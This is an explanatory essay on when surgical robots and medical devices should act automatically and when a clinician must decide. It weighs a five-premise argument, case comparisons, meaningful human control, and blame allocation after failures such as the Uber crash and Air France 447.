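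But a device can injure someone without being defective. A good defibrillator will occasionally give an unnecessary shock, and the law requires only the safety that people are entitled to expect. In most member states, a manufacturer can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. A learned policy's rare failures may lead to disputes about what more testing would have shown. If neither the manufacturer nor the hospital is liable, the patient bears the loss unless insurance or a public scheme covers it. Sweden and France both have schemes that compensate some injured patients without anyone being at fault.

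## Where should the line run between automatic action and human decision?

A machine should act without waiting for a person if waiting would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. Few people would object to that rule for a table saw, but it is harder to accept for a robot that cuts living tissue, partly because the rule depends on several claims that may not be true of every machine.

### The argument for acting without approval

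The full argument has five premises:

1. The hazard develops too fast for a person to prevent the harm.
2. Nobody can slow the process down enough to give a person time.
3. The machine detects the hazard reliably.
4. A false activation does less harm than a delay.
5. The machine's response is narrow, and somebody has tested it.

If all five are true, asking a person for approval at that moment only adds delay, so the machine should act by itself. The argument doesn't cover earlier decisions, such as whether to use the machine on this patient.

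One objection to the first premise is that reaction times understate what surgeons can do, because good surgeons anticipate hazards. A surgeon who knows that an artery lies behind the tissue slows down before there is anything to react to. This applies to a surgeon holding the instrument, but less to one watching a robot, who can't be sure what it will do next. A manufacturer could settle the question by giving surgeons realistic, unexpected faults and timing their responses from the earliest sign a person could use. The premise also has to cover people who are absent, such as a cardiologist who could respond in time but can't watch a defibrillator patient day and night.

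The second premise, that the machine can't go slower, is often the weakest, because a designer may claim it when slowing down would merely be less convenient. Slowing a robot from 50 mm/s to 0.74 mm/s for the last 2 mm before an artery would give the surgeon 2.7 seconds, about the average takeover time for drivers. A hundred such approaches would add only about four and a half minutes to the operation. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that designers can also change the machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. In surgery, a clamp can keep a bone still. The premise holds when the body sets the speed, as with sudden eye movements, or when the extra time under anaesthetic would do more harm than the automatic function.

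The third premise is doubtful because a detector can pass its tests by responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It did well until it was tested on a husky in the snow. A skull drill's clutch likewise responds to falling resistance, not to the brain's covering, and in thin bone the drop in resistance may not coincide with reaching the covering. Testers therefore need to look for cases where the signal and the hazard don't match, and to count both false alarms and failures to act.

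The fourth premise depends on weighing the deaths a protective device prevents against the injuries it causes, and designers tend to see the deaths prevented more clearly. The best answer to this objection is a trial like the one that led doctors to make defibrillators wait before shocking. But some patients might accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid painful shocks, and a doctor can only find that out by asking them beforehand.

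An automatic function with a narrow task can still kill people, as the flight-control software MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Designers can limit how forcefully, how long and how often such a function may act, and test it with failed sensors and every alarm sounding.

The case for automatic action also rests on an unstated moral premise, that a machine may act on a person's body without anyone approving that particular act. In the debate about autonomous weapons, some people hold that a machine should never control life and death, however well it works. This objection seems much less convincing for a defibrillator, which acts for the patient's benefit and with consent given in advance. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) suggests that patients may need to know what power the surgeon has to override the robot before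 they can properly accept the risk.

### Five machines compared

The table applies the five premises to machines that differ widely in speed and independence. The gallbladder robot is SRT-H, in a hypothetical operation on a patient.

| Premise | Tracked eye laser | Self-stopping skull drill | Implanted defibrillator | Saw that detects skin | Gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast for a person | Yes | Yes, when the bone gives way | No, but nobody is there to act | Yes | Only for sudden movements near something delicate |
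| Can't be slowed | Yes, the eye sets the speed | Partly, since a motor could control the drill's advance | Yes | Partly, since wood can jerk the hand forward | No |
| Reliable detection | Usually, but it can lock on to the wrong thing | Usually, but not in thin bone | Usually, but it can miss weak signals | Good in tests, but nobody counts the misses | Unproven in living tissue |
| False activation does less harm than delay | Yes, it only pauses | Yes, the surgeon restarts the drill | Depends on the rhythm and the delay | Yes, it costs a cartridge and a blade | Depends on the step, and a wrong cut may be permanent |
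| Narrow and tested | Yes | Yes | Yes, but settings differ between makers | Yes | No |

The case for letting a device act alone is strongest for the laser and the drill. It is nearly as strong for the saw, although the saw's makers should find out how often it fails to fire. The defibrillator has to act alone, but it doesn't necessarily have to act immediately.

The gallbladder robot as a whole does not satisfy all five premises, but some of its functions could. For example, an added function that stops the instruments whenever they come within 2 mm of a marked artery could satisfy them if it located the artery reliably, while the learned policy that chooses where to cut would still need a surgeon's approval. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each function should be autonomous than whether the whole robot should be.

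### Should a clinician approve every critical act?

Most people who write about surgery want the surgeon to keep the important decisions. Congdon, in *AI in the OR*, reports that surgeons must remain the final decision-makers because of concerns about governance, liability and loss of skill. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, surgeons keep primary authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. An article from the American College of Surgeons adds a reason unrelated to speed, which is that a patient may stop trusting the surgeon if an operation goes badly and nobody can properly explain what the technology did.

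Surgeons are still agreeing on what terms such as "artificial intelligence surgery" mean. An organisation for the next generation of surgeons and the editors of a surgical AI journal jointly produced the *AIONS Consensus Conference on Definitions of Artificial Intelligence Surgery, Surgomics and Robotics* (2026).

A surgeon can be the final decision-maker without approving every act. The clearest demand for such approval comes from the weapons debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that O'Connell and Asaro insist that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In surgery, the equivalent would be for the surgeon to approve each clip and each cut.

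It would be practical for the surgeon to approve each of the gallbladder robot's 17 steps. At 5 seconds per approval, this would add less than a minute and a half. The delay is well worth it, because the surgeon could check that a clip is on the right tube before the robot cuts the tube. But nobody could approve each pulse of an eye laser that fires 500 times a second.

Approval can also become a formality. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argued in 2013 that a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything else, isn't in meaningful control. Ficuciello and colleagues apply the same standard to surgery. If a robot proposes a plan, the surgeon has to understand the reasons for it, compare it with the alternatives and have time to decide.

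Even people who want to keep humans in the loop make exceptions. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), by a team mainly from London hospitals and King's College London, predicts that surgeons will keep supervising and making high-level decisions. It also predicts that operating rooms will have a machine that gives chest compressions, monitors the heart and delivers shocks by itself. The two predictions are compatible if the rule is to ask a person whenever there is time, but not if a clinician must approve every critical act.

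### Is a stop control enough?

Others think a surgeon doesn't have to approve each act if they are watching and can stop the machine. Yip and Das took roughly this view in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*. Patients seem to want at least this much oversight. Those interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to oversee decisions and adapt to changes during the operation, which involves more than being ready to stop the machine.

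Supervision works well for a bone mill, which a surgeon can usually stop in time and without harm, but it is more demanding in soft tissue. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, which mills bone, with STAR, which stitches bowel. Both robots carry out a task while the surgeon watches, but bowel moves and changes shape less predictably than bone, so STAR's supervisor has to check more often and judge whether the robot has adapted correctly.

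Robots that would sew tiny blood vessels together are meant partly to let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, the hospital still needs the expert. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this but don't claim that it would. The same problem would arise with stroke robots in hospitals without a specialist.

Critics of nominal oversight argue that a supervisor who can't intervene in practice may be worse than none, because everyone else relies on that supervisor. Suppose a hospital will accept 1 injury in 10,000 operations. The manufacturer assumes that surgeons will catch 90% of the robot's failures, so it allows the robot to fail 10 times in 10,000 operations. If surgeons actually catch only 10%, there will be 9 injuries. If the manufacturer had assumed that surgeons would catch none, it would have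 had to build a robot that failed only once in 10,000 operations.

The manufacturer's assumption causes the harm in this example. If the robot is just as reliable as it would have been without a surgeon present, catching 10% of failures is better than catching none. It therefore makes sense to keep the surgeon in the room but leave the surgeon out of the safety calculation until tests show how many failures surgeons catch.

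A human supervisor can replace a faster protection, as a fatal accident in Arizona shows. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Elish (2019) reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features, but these were off while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a news report that the Volvo's own system would have been expected to stop the car in time.

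### Who takes the blame?

The police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

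Elish's other examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then stopped because the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

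American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this focus. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if it does that and the aircraft still crashes, only the pilot can have failed.

The Air France pilots had more control than a surgeon with 0.2 seconds to react, since more than four minutes passed between the sensors freezing and the crash. Their problem was confusing information, and some of the criticism of them may have been fair. Elish also chose a handful of famous accidents and studied public perceptions, not court judgments, so her work shows that this kind of blame occurs but not how often. In her counterexample, the Therac-25, newspapers blamed the computer, partly, she suggests, because the accidents became public only after investigators had traced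 the fault to the manufacturer.

Surgeons are easy to blame in this way because the patient knows them and has probably never met the engineers. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* notes that people remain legally and ethically responsible, although researchers have done comparatively little work on how operators can make sure a robot is working safely.

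Ficuciello and colleagues propose a fairer test, under which a surgeon might be responsible for harm a robot causes if the surgeon neglected a duty of control and fulfilling it might have prevented the harm. To apply this test, a hospital would need a record of when the first sign of trouble appeared, when the machine gave an alert and when the surgeon responded.

### What makes human control meaningful?

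The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, to make it something engineers could design for.

Tracking means that the machine would behave differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that matter for them, were different. A doctor wants a defibrillator to shock a deadly rhythm and leave a harmless one alone. A device that can tell these rhythms apart and act accordingly tracks the doctor's reasons even if the doctor is asleep in another city, but one that shocks every fast heartbeat does not.

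Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a drill's engineers know that its clutch may not release in thin bone but think the surgeon is responsible for using it properly, while the surgeon accepts responsibility but believes the clutch always works. Nobody meets both requirements, so the drill is not under meaningful human control, even though the surgeon is holding it.

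A person can have meaningful control over a machine even if it acts in milliseconds, and making the machine wait for approval doesn't guarantee that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of aircraft systems that steer away from a collision. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it, and there are rules for when to do so. Much of the pilot's responsibility comes earlier, in checking that the system will allow the pilot to do what is right. If the pilot couldn't have discovered a fault, responsibility may lie with the designers or the people who maintained the aircraft.

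The two conditions are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to decide how reliable the tracking must be, and that people may disagree about whose reasons count. For example, a patient may want as few shocks as possible while the doctor wants the longest survival. Control also doesn't guarantee a good result, because a machine can carry out a bad decision exactly as intended.

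*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of how the idea is used in medicine, found that the literature often mentions clinicians as the people in control. That description fits a robot that a surgeon steers, but an engineer may have set the response of a fast automatic function years before the operation.

### Moving control to another time scale

A person who can't control a single event may still control what leads up to it and what happens afterwards.

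| When | What people can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | Whether to use the machine | A surgeon rules out laser surgery because the cornea is too thin |
| Before treatment | What limits to set | A doctor chooses the heart rate at which a defibrillator will act |
| At the start | Whether this plan should go ahead | A surgeon approves the plan for milling a hip |
| During treatment | Whether to continue | A surgeon keeps a foot on the laser's pedal |
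| Afterwards | Whether to change the settings or stop using the machine | Staff review a defibrillator's recordings |

Driving has a similar division. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio compare their idea of control with a model by the psychologist Michon, which divides driving into planning the journey, manoeuvring in traffic and continuously handling the car. A surgeon who leaves the aiming of each pulse to a laser still decides what shape the cornea should have, just as a driver who leaves only the handling to the car still decides where to go.

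Setting a device in advance gives a person control only over the situations they foresee. A doctor who sets a defibrillator's threshold may not foresee that the device will miss weak signals and cancel a shock, as happened to one patient who died.

Writers on weapons disagree about the same question. Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control through careful planning, even if nobody approves the individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that commanders can judge all they need to about a complex weapon, including how it will behave in a particular place. A surgeon may be no better able to judge a learned policy. A drill's instructions can state how thick the bone must be, but nobody can yet specify as clearly which gallbladders SRT-H will fail on.

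A pedal gives the surgeon control during treatment, but only over problems that last long enough to notice. Reviewing records afterward can help only future patients. It has to be routine, or failures may be found only by chance, as the missed shocks at Barts Heart Centre were.

### A robot that has to stop sudden bleeding

Sudden bleeding is the hardest case because the response requires both speed and judgement. The surgeon has to find the source and choose whether to press on it, clip it, seal it with heat, sew it, or open the abdomen. A clip in the wrong place could block a bile duct or cut off part of the liver's blood supply.

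Suppose that a robot nicks an artery that loses 500 ml of blood a minute, and that 10 ml is enough to hide the artery from the camera. The artery disappears from view after

10 ml / (500 ml / 60 s) = 1.2 seconds

but the patient takes two minutes to lose a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood. A surgeon who needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, as drivers do, would be too late to see where the blood came from. The same surgeon would still have time to choose a treatment if somebody or something slowed the bleeding.

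A designer could therefore divide the response between the robot and the surgeon. The robot would stop cutting, record where the blood first appeared and press gently on that spot with a fixed maximum force. Pressing on healthy tissue for a few seconds usually does little harm, so the robot could do this even if it wasn't sure that an artery was bleeding. The surgeon would then decide whether to place a clip, and if the pressure works, would have minutes to decide instead of a second or so.

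Ficuciello and colleagues raise another possibility, in which the robot carries out its own plan unless the surgeon vetoes it within a short time. A veto window of half a second would be too short for most surgeons, even if they were expecting the question, because just choosing between two buttons takes slightly longer than that on average. Pressing first would allow a much longer window.

Pressure won't always work, because the artery may slip back into the surrounding tissue or the robot may press on the wrong place. The decision is then urgent again, and the surgeon has to take over with blood covering the view.

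Ficuciello and colleagues (2019) ask whether, in some emergencies, a robot should choose and carry out the response with no possibility of a veto. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" because the robot would have full authority over one limited task. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak and bulging part of a blood vessel, which a robot might be able to treat from inside the vessel sooner than a surgeon could. They present the question as speculative, and no robot had that authority at the time. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) again gives emergency surgery as a reason for more autonomy and acknowledges that human control may conflict with what is best for the patient.

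The conflict exists only if the robot would do better than the surgeon. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest comparing the two before giving the robot such authority, but severe bleeding is rare and dangerous, so most of the evidence would have to come from animals and simulations. The evidence would also have to include cases in which the robot detected blood but the right response was to do nothing.

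Without such evidence, the argument for letting the robot act alone fails at its third and fifth premises, however urgent the bleeding is. Applied to surgery, Bainbridge's advice about industrial plants that can fail too fast for their operators to react would mean keeping the robot away from any vessel whose bleeding it can't reliably control, unless a surgeon is beside the patient and ready to operate by hand.
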